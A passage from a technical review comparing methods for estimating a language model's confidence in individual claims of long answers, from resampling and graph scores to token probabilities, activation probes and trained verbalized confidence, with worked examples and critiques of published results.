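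The formula that Bouchard and colleagues use for this family averages the agreement between one reply and the others, but it leaves out the original claim. If all the replies agreed on a different medal, the Halvorsen Medal would still get high confidence.

### Placing claims and answers in a graph

Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, treat counting support as an operation on a graph. They split several sampled answers into claims, have a model merge duplicates into one pool, and draw a line between an answer and a claim whenever the answer entails the claim. A claim's support count is the number of lines connected to it, called its degree. Other measures of a claim's centrality in the graph also take account of which answers support it.

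Closeness centrality did best in their tests. In the version that Bouchard and colleagues use, with $S$ the pool of claims and $d$ the number of steps between two points,

$$c(s) = \frac{m + 2(|S| - 1)}{\sum_{v \neq s} d(s, v)}.$$

The numerator of a claim's closeness is the smallest possible total distance, with one step to each sample and two to each other claim. In a graph of only the ten samples and claims A to E, it is 10 + 8 = 18. If every sample contains at least one of the claims and any two claims appear together in at least one sample, the medal claim is one step from the four samples that mention it, three steps from the other six, and two steps from each of the other four claims. Its total distance is 4 + 18 + 8 = 30, so its closeness is 18/30, or 0.60. Claims A to E score 0.90, 0.82, 0.69, 0.90 and 0.60.

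Closeness ranks the claims in the same order as plain counting here, because in a graph this tightly connected it depends only on how many answers contain the claim. The order can differ when some answers are outliers, since a claim found mainly in unusual answers is farther from everything else. Closeness scores also fall in a narrower, higher range. In this graph, even a claim found in one of ten sampled answers would score 0.5.

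Jiang and colleagues report an average relative gain of 6.8% over earlier methods in AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which, like AUROC, measures ranking. They wanted to decide which claims to drop from an answer, so they didn't test calibration.

### A comparison of the scorers

Bouchard and colleagues ran the same tests on these families using five models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick. One dataset had 500 requests for biographies from the FActScore list, and the other had 400 requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each model wrote an original answer and ten samples per request, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the claims against Wikipedia. GPT-4o agreed with its grades on 89 to 92% of the claims the researchers rechecked.

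The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models, using the best variant in each family. The last two columns apply their compute formulas to an answer with 25 claims, ten samples and, for the question-based scorer, one question per claim with six replies.

| Scorer | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography | Extra model calls | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim against whole answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 | 250 |
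| Claim against closest match | not tested | not tested | 21 | 6,250 |
| Claim as a question | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 176 | 125 |
| Graph of claims and answers | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | 31 | 750 |

Bouchard and colleagues ran the matched scorer only on sentences because of the 6,250 comparisons. The best of five graph measures beat the simplest scorer in eight of the ten settings, but always by less than 0.01, and choosing the best of five gave the graph measures an advantage. The simplest scorer had the highest AUPRC in all ten settings. They recommend it as the default, which seems right because the graph needs about three times as many calls and comparisons.

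Calibration was weaker than ranking. The simplest scorer had an ECE of 10 to 15 points on biographies and 14 to 17 on the other questions, though grading mistakes could account for part of this. Closeness, a graph measure, had an ECE of 9 to 21 points. PageRank, another graph measure, had an ECE of 71 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies even though its AUROC was 0.77. The error was this large because PageRank values add up to 1 over the whole graph, so with dozens of nodes each value is close to 0, while 72% of the claims were true.

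The results come from one temperature, one entailment model and topics with long Wikipedia articles. A newer graph scorer, *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025), might also do better. It groups the points of the same kind of graph into a hierarchy and scores each claim by how hard it is to reach. On answers from DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, it had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86, against 0.78 to 0.85 for a version of semantic entropy. However, the paper's main long-form results don't include closeness, and their sample-and-count baseline scored only 0.61 to 0.65, well below what Bouchard and colleagues measured for counting on biographies, so it is hard to tell how much the hierarchy adds.

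### Errors that carry over within an answer

Counting how many sampled answers support a claim treats each claim separately, but a model writes each sentence to fit the ones before it. In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) describe a model that gets a person's profession wrong and then invents a career to match. Its sampled biographies resemble one another, so the invented details get high support. When asked only about the profession, the model gives inconsistent answers.

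IUQ (Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification) combines support counts with re-asking. It writes up to three questions for each claim and samples replies to each question. The model then estimates what percentage of the replies contradict the claim or any claim before it. One minus the average is the claim's faithfulness $F$. A weight then carries unfaithfulness forward to later claims:

$$W(c_i) = \sum_{j \le i} \bigl(1 - F(c_j)\bigr)\, e^{-\lambda (i-j)}.$$

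Suppose the replies contradict the chemist's doctorate year half the time and her medal 40% of the time, but never contradict the other claims. If $\lambda$ is set so that influence halves at each step, the weights for A to E are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.525. Her field, claim D, looks doubtful only because it follows the doubtful year. That is reasonable if the model chose the field to fit an invented career, but not if it only misremembered a date.

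In the published equation, the final uncertainty is the support count multiplied by $W$. This would make a doubtful claim more uncertain when more samples agree with it, which is the opposite of what the paper describes, so the equation is probably misprinted.

Fan and colleagues tested six models on 50 biographies and 50 topics from LongFact. IUQ's average AUROC on biographies was 0.864, compared with 0.833 for counting and 0.841 for closeness. On LongFact it was 0.740, compared with 0.723 and 0.714. Removing the carry-over lowered the average for four of the models only from 0.856 to 0.849 on biographies and from 0.738 to 0.733 on LongFact, so most of the improvement comes from re-asking. Re-asking did badly in the comparison by Bouchard and colleagues. It probably works better in IUQ because IUQ checks the replies against the claim and keeps the support count, whereas the question-based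 scorers in that comparison looked only at whether the replies agreed with one another. IUQ uses about 47% more tokens than the graph method, which is already one of the more compute-intensive methods.

### When agreement is not evidence

As more answers are sampled, the share that support a claim approaches the probability that a new answer from the model contains it. Calibration requires the probability that the claim is true. The two match only if the model makes claims about as often as they are true, and more sampling cannot correct a difference between them.

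Agreement and correctness differ most when the model has learned a misconception. Meyer and colleagues tested this on the short trivia questions whose reference answers they had corrected by hand. They drew three extra answers for each of 99 questions and scored their agreement with the original answer. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors, and all three extra answers repeated four of them. Claude Sonnet 5 made eight errors, and all three extra answers repeated two of them. The repeated errors included a wrong boxer and a wrong origin for the ambulance. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet, and was the weakest signal they tried on either model. Six unanimous errors out of 17 is a small sample, compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 62%, and the answers were short. But even if only a quarter of DeepSeek's errors were repeated with full agreement, that would be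 a serious problem for anyone who treats agreement as proof.

Semantic entropy has the same limit by design. Farquhar and colleagues use it to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary, which are only a subset of a model's false statements. If a model gives the same wrong date every time, the entropy of its answers is 0 and the method misses the error.

Resampling may also work less well on more accurate models. LUQ had its weakest correlation on GPT-4, which was the most accurate of the six models Zhang and colleagues tested and gave answers that varied little. In Bouchard and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o was the most accurate model on biographies and had the lowest AUROC for every claim scorer family. GPT-4o was also the most accurate on science and geography, but there its claims were among the easiest to rank.

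Sampling can also make the opposite error and give low confidence to true details that a model seldom mentions. A biography of about 90 words has room for some 22 claims, so a model that knows a hundred true things about a person will leave most of them out each time. Bouchard and colleagues found that all the samples together contained about three times as many different claims as one answer. If ten answers contain about 22 claims each and share a pool of 66, the average claim appears in only about a third of the answers, although 65 to 79% of claims in the original answers were true. An obscure but correct fact, such as the name of the chemist's thesis adviser, could therefore get a confidence of 0.1 because it was not important enough to repeat. Zhang and colleagues found that answers about rarer people were both less factual and more varied, which supports the assumption for whole topics.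 That finding is weak evidence about rare facts within a topic, where asking a direct question is probably a better test.

A small number of samples gives a noisy estimate. If 40% of a model's answers mention the medal, ten samples give a confidence with a standard error of about 0.15, and roughly one time in twenty at least seven of the ten will mention it. With three samples, the confidence can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. Ranking claims is less sensitive to this noise. Bouchard and colleagues found that going from one sample to three raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, and that going beyond five usually added less than 0.01, although Zhao and colleagues got their best long-form results with nine or ten. With five samples, the simplest scorer needs six extra model calls and 125 comparisons to check one answer of 25 claims.

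## Estimating confidence from the model's probabilities, activations and self-judgement

Resampling requires several extra answers per question, and it misses any error that the model repeats every time. Other methods need only the answer the model has already written. They estimate confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the model's own judgement of each claim, or the model's activations (the numbers the network computes internally as it writes).

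### Pooling token probabilities over a claim

One can estimate confidence in a claim by finding the words that express it and combining their token probabilities. Suppose the model wrote the claim about Marta Kolvig's doctorate with these probabilities.

| Word | took | her | doctorate | in | 1958 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Multiplying the word probabilities gives 0.19, the probability of this exact wording. The product shrinks with every added word, so long claims look doubtful. The geometric mean removes that effect and gives 0.72, but it averages the uncertain year with words that carry no information. (Perplexity, another common measure, is 1 divided by this mean.) The lowest probability is 0.5, for "took", which could have been "received" without changing the fact. Other measures use the entropy at each word, which measures how widely the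 model spread its probability over the possible next words. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest entropy in a claim worked noticeably better than the average in preliminary tests.

Pooling takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes these probabilities anyway. The main obstacle is access. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, note that the interfaces to most frontier models don't provide the probabilities. How useful they are also depends on the model. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, tested six such measures on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The best AUROC was 0.84 for GPT-4o but 0.54, close to guessing, for Gemini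 2.5 Pro.

*A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) also points out that a statement can be false even when each of its tokens is very probable given the ones before it. For instance, once a model has invented a career in chemistry for someone, "electrochemistry" may be a very likely next word.

### Separating doubt from wording

Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three sources of uncertainty that can lower a word's probability: which kind of fact to give next, such as a field of study or a place of work; which synonym to use; and what the fact itself is. Only the last matters for fact-checking, so their method, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), tries to remove the other two.

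For each word, the method takes the model's most likely alternatives and puts each in place of the original. An entailment model then compares the two versions of the text up to that word. If the new version entails the original, the alternative has the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, it gives a different answer to the same question. If it does neither, the method treats it as a different kind of claim and ignores it. Then

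$$\mathrm{CCP}(\text{word}) = \frac{\text{probability of alternatives with the same meaning}}{\text{probability of alternatives with the same meaning or a contradicting one}},$$

where the original word counts among those with the same meaning. Suppose the model had these options after "She worked in".

| Alternative | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|
| electrochemistry (original) | 0.50 | same meaning |
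| Oslo | 0.25 | neither |
| electrochemical | 0.10 | same meaning |
| biochemistry | 0.05 | contradicts |

The CCP is 0.60/0.65, or 0.92, although the word's own probability was only 0.50. For the year, suppose 1958 has probability 0.6, 1957 has 0.2 and 1959 has 0.1. All three are competing answers to the same question, so the CCP is 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, which still reflects the model's doubt about the year. The confidence in a claim is the product of its words' CCPs, with words such as "the" and "in" fixed at 1.

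Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies written by seven models in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian, using FActScore's automatic grader to label the claims. They report strong improvements over the pooled measures and over P(True), in which the model judges the claim itself. In a biography of Madonna, CCP flagged a wrong number of Grammy awards, whereas the plain product of probabilities flagged a correct claim. In their human evaluation, CCP was competitive with a fact-checking tool that uses outside sources.

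CCP needs the probabilities of the alternatives to each chosen word as well as of the word itself. It generates no new answers but requires many comparisons. With ten alternatives per word and four content words per claim, an answer of 25 claims takes about 900 comparisons, while the simplest resampling scorer takes 250 with ten samples.

CCP depends on alternative answers contradicting each other, and often they don't. Suppose the model gave the invented "Halvorsen Medal" a probability of 0.4 and two other medals 0.2 each. One person can win all three, so the entailment model may well label the other two "neither". CCP would then ignore them and give the Halvorsen Medal a confidence of 1. Ignoring compatible alternatives does help with true claims that have several right answers, such as the profession of someone who both acts and sings.

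### Claims that the model never wrote

A splitter might turn the words in the first table into "Marta Kolvig took her doctorate in 1958." The model never wrote that sentence, so there are no recorded probabilities for it. Fadeeva and colleagues match each claim to the words it came from in the original text and pool only those words' probabilities. A word may belong to several claims, and their display highlights it as doubtful only if none of those claims is reliable.

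Matching claims to the original words is harder when the splitter paraphrases or draws out implications. "She took a doctorate" and "She took her doctorate in 1958" come from almost the same words. If the matching includes the year in both, doubt about the date lowers the confidence estimate for the first claim, which may be true. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that extraction also has to wait until the sentence is complete, which rules out warnings while the model is still writing. One can avoid matching by asking the model about the rewritten claim, computing fresh probabilities for it, or scoring names and dates in the original text.

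### Asking the model about each claim

P(True) shows the model a claim, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. A normalised version divides this by the combined probability of "True" and "False", so that probability on other tokens doesn't lower the confidence. Asking the model for a numeric rating instead requires no access to token probabilities. Chauhan and colleagues, for instance, use a six-step scale from 0 to 1. Either method takes one short call per claim.

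A model can be asked to judge a claim alone or with the surrounding passage. A claim shown alone must name the people and things it refers to. The passage supplies any missing context, but it also shows the model its own earlier statements, which may make an invented detail look plausible because it fits with them. The large calibration error that *Atomic Calibration* reported for direct questions came from a version that included the passage. Chauhan and colleagues supply the original question but judge each claim separately.

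The test used paragraphs about 500 rivers and 84 edible mushrooms, with about 32 claims per paragraph. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the claims against Wikipedia. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and the range of ECE, in points, across GPT-4o and two Gemini models. The method in the last row scores each claim by the share of ten sampled answers that support it.

| Signal | AUROC, mushrooms | AUROC, rivers | ECE, mushrooms | ECE, rivers |
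|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric rating | 0.55–0.61 | 0.54–0.57 | 31–41 | 40–48 |
| P(True) | 0.59–0.70 | 0.56–0.65 | 26–42 | 37–49 |
| Support in samples | 0.66–0.72 | 0.66–0.67 | 13–19 | 16–20 |

Self-judgement was poorly calibrated here, mostly because of overconfidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 48% of its river claims, and its P(True) had an ECE of 49 points. Being certain of every claim would have given an ECE of 52 points. Grading errors may explain part of this miscalibration, but the support counts did clearly better when evaluated against the same labels.

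### Comparing a claim's likelihood as a truth and as a falsehood

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, reverse the question. They measure how likely the model is to write the claim after the prompt "The following statement is factually true:" and after the same prompt with "false". With $L$ tokens in the claim $y$, the evidence and the confidence are

$$E = \frac{1}{L}\bigl[\log q(y \mid \text{true prompt}) - \log q(y \mid \text{false prompt})\bigr], \qquad c = \sigma\!\left(E + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right),$$

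where $\pi$ is the assumed share of true claims and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. They average $E$ over five paraphrased pairs of prompts, so each claim takes ten passes through the model but no new text. The user needs the probabilities of text they supply themselves, not only of text the model generates.

This method scores the claim as the splitter wrote it, so it needs no matching. A rare name or an odd phrase should lower both likelihoods by a similar amount and largely cancel out. Srey and colleagues prove that if the errors in the two log-likelihoods have equal means, a common standard deviation $s$ and a correlation $\rho$, and $\pi$ is correct, then the calibration error (here a root-mean-square gap) is at most

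$$\frac{s}{2\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

The bound approaches 0 as the two errors become perfectly correlated. They leave open whether the errors of real models are that similar.

Their test used 48,680 short true and false statements in eight languages and 12 models of up to 14 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The table gives averages over the eight languages.

| Method | ECE (points) | Brier | AUROC |
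|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 12.9 | 0.264 | 0.57 |
| P(True) | 33.9 | 0.379 | 0.59 |
| P(True), normalised | 20.6 | 0.269 | 0.69 |
| Likelihood contrast | 11.5 | 0.241 | 0.69 |

The contrast ranks claims about as well as normalised P(True) and has a much lower ECE. But its Brier score of 0.241 is only a small improvement on the 0.25 that always answering 0.5 would give on balanced data. In Hindi and Thai, where the method's ECE was only about 6 points, its AUROC was about 0.6. Srey and colleagues say the ECE there is low partly because the confidences fall in a narrow range. Averaging over tokens contributes to this. If a 12-token claim has a total log-likelihood difference of 1.8, the average is 0.15 and the confidence is 0.54. Without the averaging, it would be 0.86. In the other six languages, plain sequence probability had the lower ECE.

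The result also depends on $\pi$, which they set to one half by default. When they varied the share of false statements from 10% to 90%, the ECE rose from about 10 points on balanced data to about 40 at the extreme. Setting $\pi$ to match the correct share lowered the ECE to as little as 4 points. Most claims in the biographies that Bouchard and colleagues tested were true, so the default would be too low there. Setting $\pi$ to 0.8 raises the confidence of 0.54 to 0.82. Finding the right share for a given model and topic requires grading some claims.

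The method may work less well on long answers for two other reasons. AUROC fell from 0.736 for base models to 0.652 for instruction-tuned models using their chat format, which is how most people use them. The statements were short, self-contained and taken from a dataset, and a model may find it harder to recognise its own false claims, which it wrote because they seemed likely.

### Probes on internal activations

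As a model processes a token, each layer of the network produces a list of activations called the hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from hidden states whether the text is false. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains one on long answers in which each entity, such as a name or a date, has a label of supported or hallucinated. The probe gives every token $i$ a probability of belonging to a hallucinated entity, and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens:

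$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b), \qquad \text{score}(\text{entity}) = \max_{i \in \text{entity}} p_i.$$

Here $h_i$ is the token's hidden state at one layer, and $w$ and $b$ are learned parameters. If "Halvorsen" gets 0.7 and "Medal" gets 0.3, the entity's score is 0.7 and the confidence in it is 0.3. Some versions also train small additions to the model's weights, with a penalty to limit how much this changes the model under test.

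Entities avoid the splitter problem because they have definite positions in the original text. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* uses entities for this reason, and replaces the linear probe with a small neural network to capture patterns that a linear probe misses. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses one probe to find where each entity begins and ends, a second to judge it, and two more to grade the model's attempts to correct or retract it. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) uses hidden states from all layers instead of one.

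Probes generate no extra text and can flag a doubtful name as soon as the model writes it. They need access to the hidden states, which in practice limits them to open-weight models or to developers monitoring their own models. Most also need labelled answers from the model they will monitor, although a few are trained without labels.

Probes also learn the flaws in their labels. *Real-Time Detection* labels an entity as hallucinated when the evidence is against it and also when there is too little evidence, so a probe could learn to flag obscure facts along with false ones. Tokens outside entities are always labelled 0, so the probe learns to ignore false statements that contain no name or date, such as "she never returned to research". Using the highest token probability as the entity's score also tends to give longer names higher scores. Even if each token's probability is well calibrated,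 the highest of several tends to be too high, so the entity's score needs recalibration before it is used as a probability.

### Where the signal is inside the model

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli et al., 2026) compares four places to measure uncertainty: the updates that each component of the network writes, the hidden state, the next-token probabilities, and the distribution of meanings over sampled answers. Each of the last three can be computed from the one before it, but each step discards information. For example, the step from token probabilities to meanings discards wording. Lost information cannot be recovered at a later step, so in principle a probe on the hidden state can do at least as well as any score based on token probabilities.

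One study trained classifiers to predict whether answers were correct, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three question sets. The first classifiers used features from 20 sampled answers, and later ones added token probabilities, hidden states and component updates in turn. The largest gain from adding hidden states was for an instruction-tuned Qwen model on PopQA, a set of factual questions, where AUROC rose from 0.929 to 0.965. For the same model on TriviaQA, it rose from 0.884 to 0.908. In the other seven comparisons the change was at most 0.008, and in one it was negative.

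Hidden states helped most on questions where the model was confident and wrong, which is where resampling is weakest. The experiment doesn't show how well hidden states work alone, because every classifier was also given the sampled answers. Its questions had short or multiple-choice answers, so the gains may differ for claims within a paragraph, where earlier errors affect later text.

### Training a classifier to combine signals

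Chauhan and colleagues also trained classifiers to combine signals into one confidence score. For the river and mushroom claims, the inputs were P(True), the numeric rating and six graph measures computed from ten sampled answers, so the combination still requires resampling. They tried a weighted average, logistic regression and two decision-tree methods, and repeated the test on 25 random splits of the data.

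Across all nine datasets, which also include short questions and code, the best combination had a higher AUROC than the best single signal in 30 of 32 settings and the lowest ECE in 29. On long answers, AUROC rose by only about 0.01 to 0.04, but ECE fell much more, to between 3 and 7 points for logistic regression, compared with 13 to 20 for support in samples. However, only the combinations were trained on graded claims, and recalibrating the support counts on the same labels would probably close much of the gap in ECE.

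On short questions, combining six measures based on token probabilities beat the best single one in only 11 of 20 settings, while combining signals computed from text alone beat the best of those in 19. Chauhan and colleagues suggest this is because the token measures are too similar. They did not test token measures on claims in long answers.

The performance of the simpler combinations levelled off after training on 10 to 20% of the long-answer data. For rivers that is 50 to 100 paragraphs, or roughly 1,600 to 3,200 graded claims. A combination trained on rivers worked as well on mushrooms as one trained on mushrooms. On rivers, a combination trained on mushrooms had an AUROC at most 0.03 lower than one trained on rivers. This was an easy transfer because both sets use the same prompt and ask for encyclopaedic facts. The study did not test whether a combination trained on one model's claims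 works on another's.

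## Confidence scores that the model writes into its own answer

A model can also write its confidence into the answer, for example as a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. It writes the scores in the same pass as the text, so the user needs no extra samples, further calls or access to token probabilities. Models do this badly without training for it, so most work on the method trains them, usually by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program gives each one a number called a reward, and the training makes high-reward answers more likely. Band and colleagues base the reward on predictions that readers make from the text, while the methods in this section base it on a comparison of the model's numeric score with a grader's verdict.

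### Choosing what to say and how sure to be

P(True) and resampling judge a text that already exists, whereas a model that writes confidence scores into its own answer picks the text and the scores together, and training changes both. A common reward for a claim with confidence $c$ is $z - (z - c)^2$, where $z$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive this reward by averaging a reward for answering or abstaining over every level of risk that a user might accept. They first tried stating the accepted risk in the prompt, but the model's refusals hardly changed with it.

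If a claim has probability $q$ of being true, the best confidence is $c = q$, and the expected reward is then

$$q - q(1-q) = q^2.$$

Suppose the model gives 0.6 to "Marta Kolvig took her doctorate in 1958" and would give 0.9 to "Marta Kolvig took her doctorate in the 1950s". If both scores are accurate, the vaguer claim has the better expected Brier score, 0.09 against 0.24. A model can therefore look better calibrated by making only safe claims. ECE and Brier scores can't show whether a model has learned to judge its claims or to avoid the difficult ones. To find out, researchers have to check how the text changed, or have every model score the same text.

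### LoVeC, a score after every sentence

In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), some of whom also developed LUQ, trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence.

1. The untrained model writes answers, and GPT-4o rates each sentence from 0 (entirely false) to 10 (entirely true) with Wikipedia pages or search results at hand.
2. The model trains for one pass on those answers, with the ratings inserted as scores. This mainly teaches the format.
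3. A second pass uses one of two methods. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average reward more likely. DPO trains on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely than the other. Here both answers contain the same sentences, but one carries the grader's ratings and the other random wrong scores.

With the rating $f_i$ and the score $c_i$ of sentence $i$ both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the main part of the GRPO reward is

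$$r = \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 + \frac{f_i \ln c_i + (1-f_i)\ln(1-c_i)}{R_{\max}}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ and $R_{\max}$ are constants. GPT-4o would cost too much at this stage, so a frozen copy of the model itself does the rating, again with evidence. The published code also stretches the reward and adds a small bonus for accuracy. It gives these rewards per sentence:

| Sentence | Score 0 | Score 5 | Score 9 | Score 10 |
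|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −30.1 | 28.5 | 32.4 | 33.1 |
| False | 31.6 | 27.0 | 17.2 | −31.6 |

A score of 10 has a higher expected reward than a score of 9 only if the sentence is more than about 98.5% likely to be true. A false sentence scored 0 gets almost as much reward as a true one scored 10, so the model has little incentive to write true sentences rather than false ones. It has some incentive to avoid uncertain sentences, since one with a 50% chance of being true gets at most 27.7 on average.

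Zhang and colleagues use two settings to test whether a model gains by choosing safe statements. In free tagging, the model writes its own answer and gives it confidence scores. In tagging of fixed text, which they call iterative tagging, the untrained model writes the answer, and the trained model scores its sentences in order, seeing the earlier sentences and their scores. Only the scores can differ in the second setting, so a model can't gain by choosing safe statements.

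The training questions came from WildHallucinations, a set of 7,919 things that people had asked chatbots about. The table shows Llama 3 8B's results on a held-out tenth of that set and on the people from FActScore's list. Because the ratings are fractions, the Brier score and ECE compare each confidence score with a rating instead of a 0 or 1. All values are multiplied by 100, so Spearman's rank correlation is 100 when the confidence scores order the sentences exactly as the ratings do, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

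| Method | Brier, Wild | ECE, Wild | Rank, Wild | Brier, people | ECE, people | Rank, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from the untrained model | 10.8 | 6.0 | 9.1 | 20.9 | 24.1 | 1.2 |
| P(True) after fine-tuning | 16.4 | 19.5 | 47.5 | 15.2 | 21.7 | 39.8 |
| LUQ | 14.5 | 21.5 | 56.8 | 20.0 | 29.5 | 63.8 |
| LoVeC without step 3's methods, fixed text | 9.1 | 15.2 | 51.1 | 16.6 | 25.8 | 56.0 |
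| LoVeC with GRPO, fixed text | 5.7 | 2.5 | 57.0 | 8.5 | 4.2 | 64.7 |
| LoVeC with DPO, fixed text | 6.0 | 5.0 | 60.4 | 9.0 | 7.3 | 65.6 |
| LoVeC with GRPO, free | 6.0 | 8.2 | 63.1 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 68.7 |
| LoVeC with DPO, free | 6.3 | 5.4 | 62.1 | 9.2 | 6.1 | 67.4 |

On fixed text, LoVeC ranks sentences only slightly better than LUQ. Its ECE is much better, though recalibrating LUQ on LoVeC's graded training answers would probably close much of that gap. LoVeC is also about 20 times faster. Averaging the two scores usually worsened ECE but raised the rank correlation by about 5 points, so each score contains information the other lacks.

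LoVeC did not outperform other methods in every test. With Gemma on PopQA, its GRPO version had an ECE of 18.1 on fixed text, worse than LUQ's 15.1. On short trivia questions, LoVeC's AUROC was 0.69 to 0.71, while a method trained on that dataset reached 0.86. Zhang and colleagues say that LoVeC approaches the other method's performance, which seems generous. One of their examples contains a serious error. The model assigns a confidence of 8 out of 10 to the false statement that a court ruling gave the evaluation of expert evidence to a panel of scientific advisers, and 10 to a later sentence that says the task belongs to the trial judge.

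Training doesn't seem to have made the model retreat to safe statements. The average rating of its answers rose only from 0.72 to 0.73 or 0.74, and such a retreat would have raised it more. Average answer length was 134 words before training and 131 to 134 after it. The researchers also read 100 answers per method and found no repeated or templated text. They didn't directly measure how specific the answers were, but the good results on fixed text suggest that the model learned to judge sentences.

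### CURE, a score for every claim

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, attach a confidence score to each claim. Their method, CURE, has the model reason about each claim before answering and explain in words how sure it is and why. The model then lists the claims, each written to stand alone and followed by its score from 0 to 1. It writes the final answer from this list, leaving out claims that score below 0.8.

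1. **Format.** The model trains on about 3,000 examples of its own output, after VeriScore has checked the claims and a larger model has corrected the confidences. It then trains with GRPO to write claims that are relevant, checkable and faithful to its reasoning.
2. **Calibration.** From four attempts at each question, the researchers take the one with the worst Brier score. The larger model rewrites its confidences and the reasoning behind them, leaving the claims alone. DPO trains the model to prefer the corrected version.
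3. **Factual accuracy.** GRPO rewards each claim with $z_k - \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is 0.6. The reward affects only the words of the claims, so this stage does not directly train the confidences.

The third stage is designed to encourage safe claims. A claim with probability $q$ of being true adds $q - 0.6$ on average, so the model gains by dropping any claim with a probability below 60%. For the chemist, the field adds 0.3, the year adds nothing and the medal subtracts 0.2.

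The comparison methods were the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, with confidence scores pooled from token probabilities; *LitCab*, which adjusts those probabilities; and L2RF, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards accuracy, detail and relevance but produces no confidence scores. On FactBench, a set of questions that tend to provoke false answers, 84.4% of CURE's claims were supported, compared with 77.1% of L2RF's. On LongFact, the figures were 90.2% and 79.4%. The table shows the results on biographies.

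| Model | Claims supported (%) | ECE (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.7 | 12.4 | 0.691 |
| LitCab | 45.7 | 12.5 | 0.693 |
| L2RF | 47.1 | – | – |
| CURE after format training | 49.2 | 43.8 | 0.618 |
| CURE after calibration training | 64.7 | 19.5 | 0.688 |
| CURE after accuracy training | 65.9 | 18.9 | 0.676 |

Most of the accuracy gain appears after the calibration stage, even though that stage trains on pairs with identical claims. Liu and Wang conclude that better calibration also helps the model write accurate claims. A simpler explanation is that the 0.8 threshold removes more false claims when the scores are better. The accuracy comparison is also uneven, because CURE supplies its own list of claims while VeriScore extracts the claims from the other models' answers.

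CURE's confidences are less impressive. On biographies, they ranked claims slightly worse than the base model's token probabilities did and had a higher ECE. Liu and Wang attribute this to the base model's uniformly low confidence, but uniform confidence would give an AUROC of 0.5, and the base model's was 0.691. On FactBench, CURE had the best AUROC, 0.667 against 0.541 for the base model, but its Brier score was 0.195. If the accuracy and Brier figures cover the same claims, giving every claim a confidence of 0.84, CURE's accuracy, would have scored about 0.13, which is better. Liu and Wang did not test a resampling method.

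Dropping claims should reduce coverage, so they measured recall on FactRBench, which supplies a list of reference claims for each question. They report that CURE keeps recall competitive with the base model's, but this depends on $\epsilon$. When $\epsilon$ is 1.0, even a true claim adds only $1 - 1 = 0$ to the reward, and the model wrote cautious answers with lower recall. The graph of this result uses accuracy from the other three question sets and recall from FactRBench, so it doesn't show both effects on the same answers.

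### Scores that collapse onto a few high values

Liu and Wang also tried training accuracy and calibration together, with a reward that added a Brier term to the accuracy term. About the same share of the model's claims on FactBench were supported, 83.9% at best, but roughly 95% of its confidence scores exceeded 0.9 and its AUROC was at most 0.621. They explain that as the answers improve, most claims are true, so high confidence is nearly always right. They add that GRPO compares whole answers containing different claims, so differences in accuracy outweigh differences in how well the confidence scores fit the claims.

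Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trace the problem to the model's habits before reinforcement learning begins. Three untrained models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, gave confidence below 0.5 to fewer than 5% of their answers, and their wrong answers also clustered at high values. Training then learns only from scores that the model happens to try. If the model gives the value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the pressure to change how often it does so is

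$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for that value and $J$ the average reward over all values. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model says 0.9 in 98% of attempts and 0.5 in the other 2%. With the Brier reward, the pressure towards 0.5 is about 0.003. If the model tried each value half the time, it would be 0.04, about 13 times as strong.

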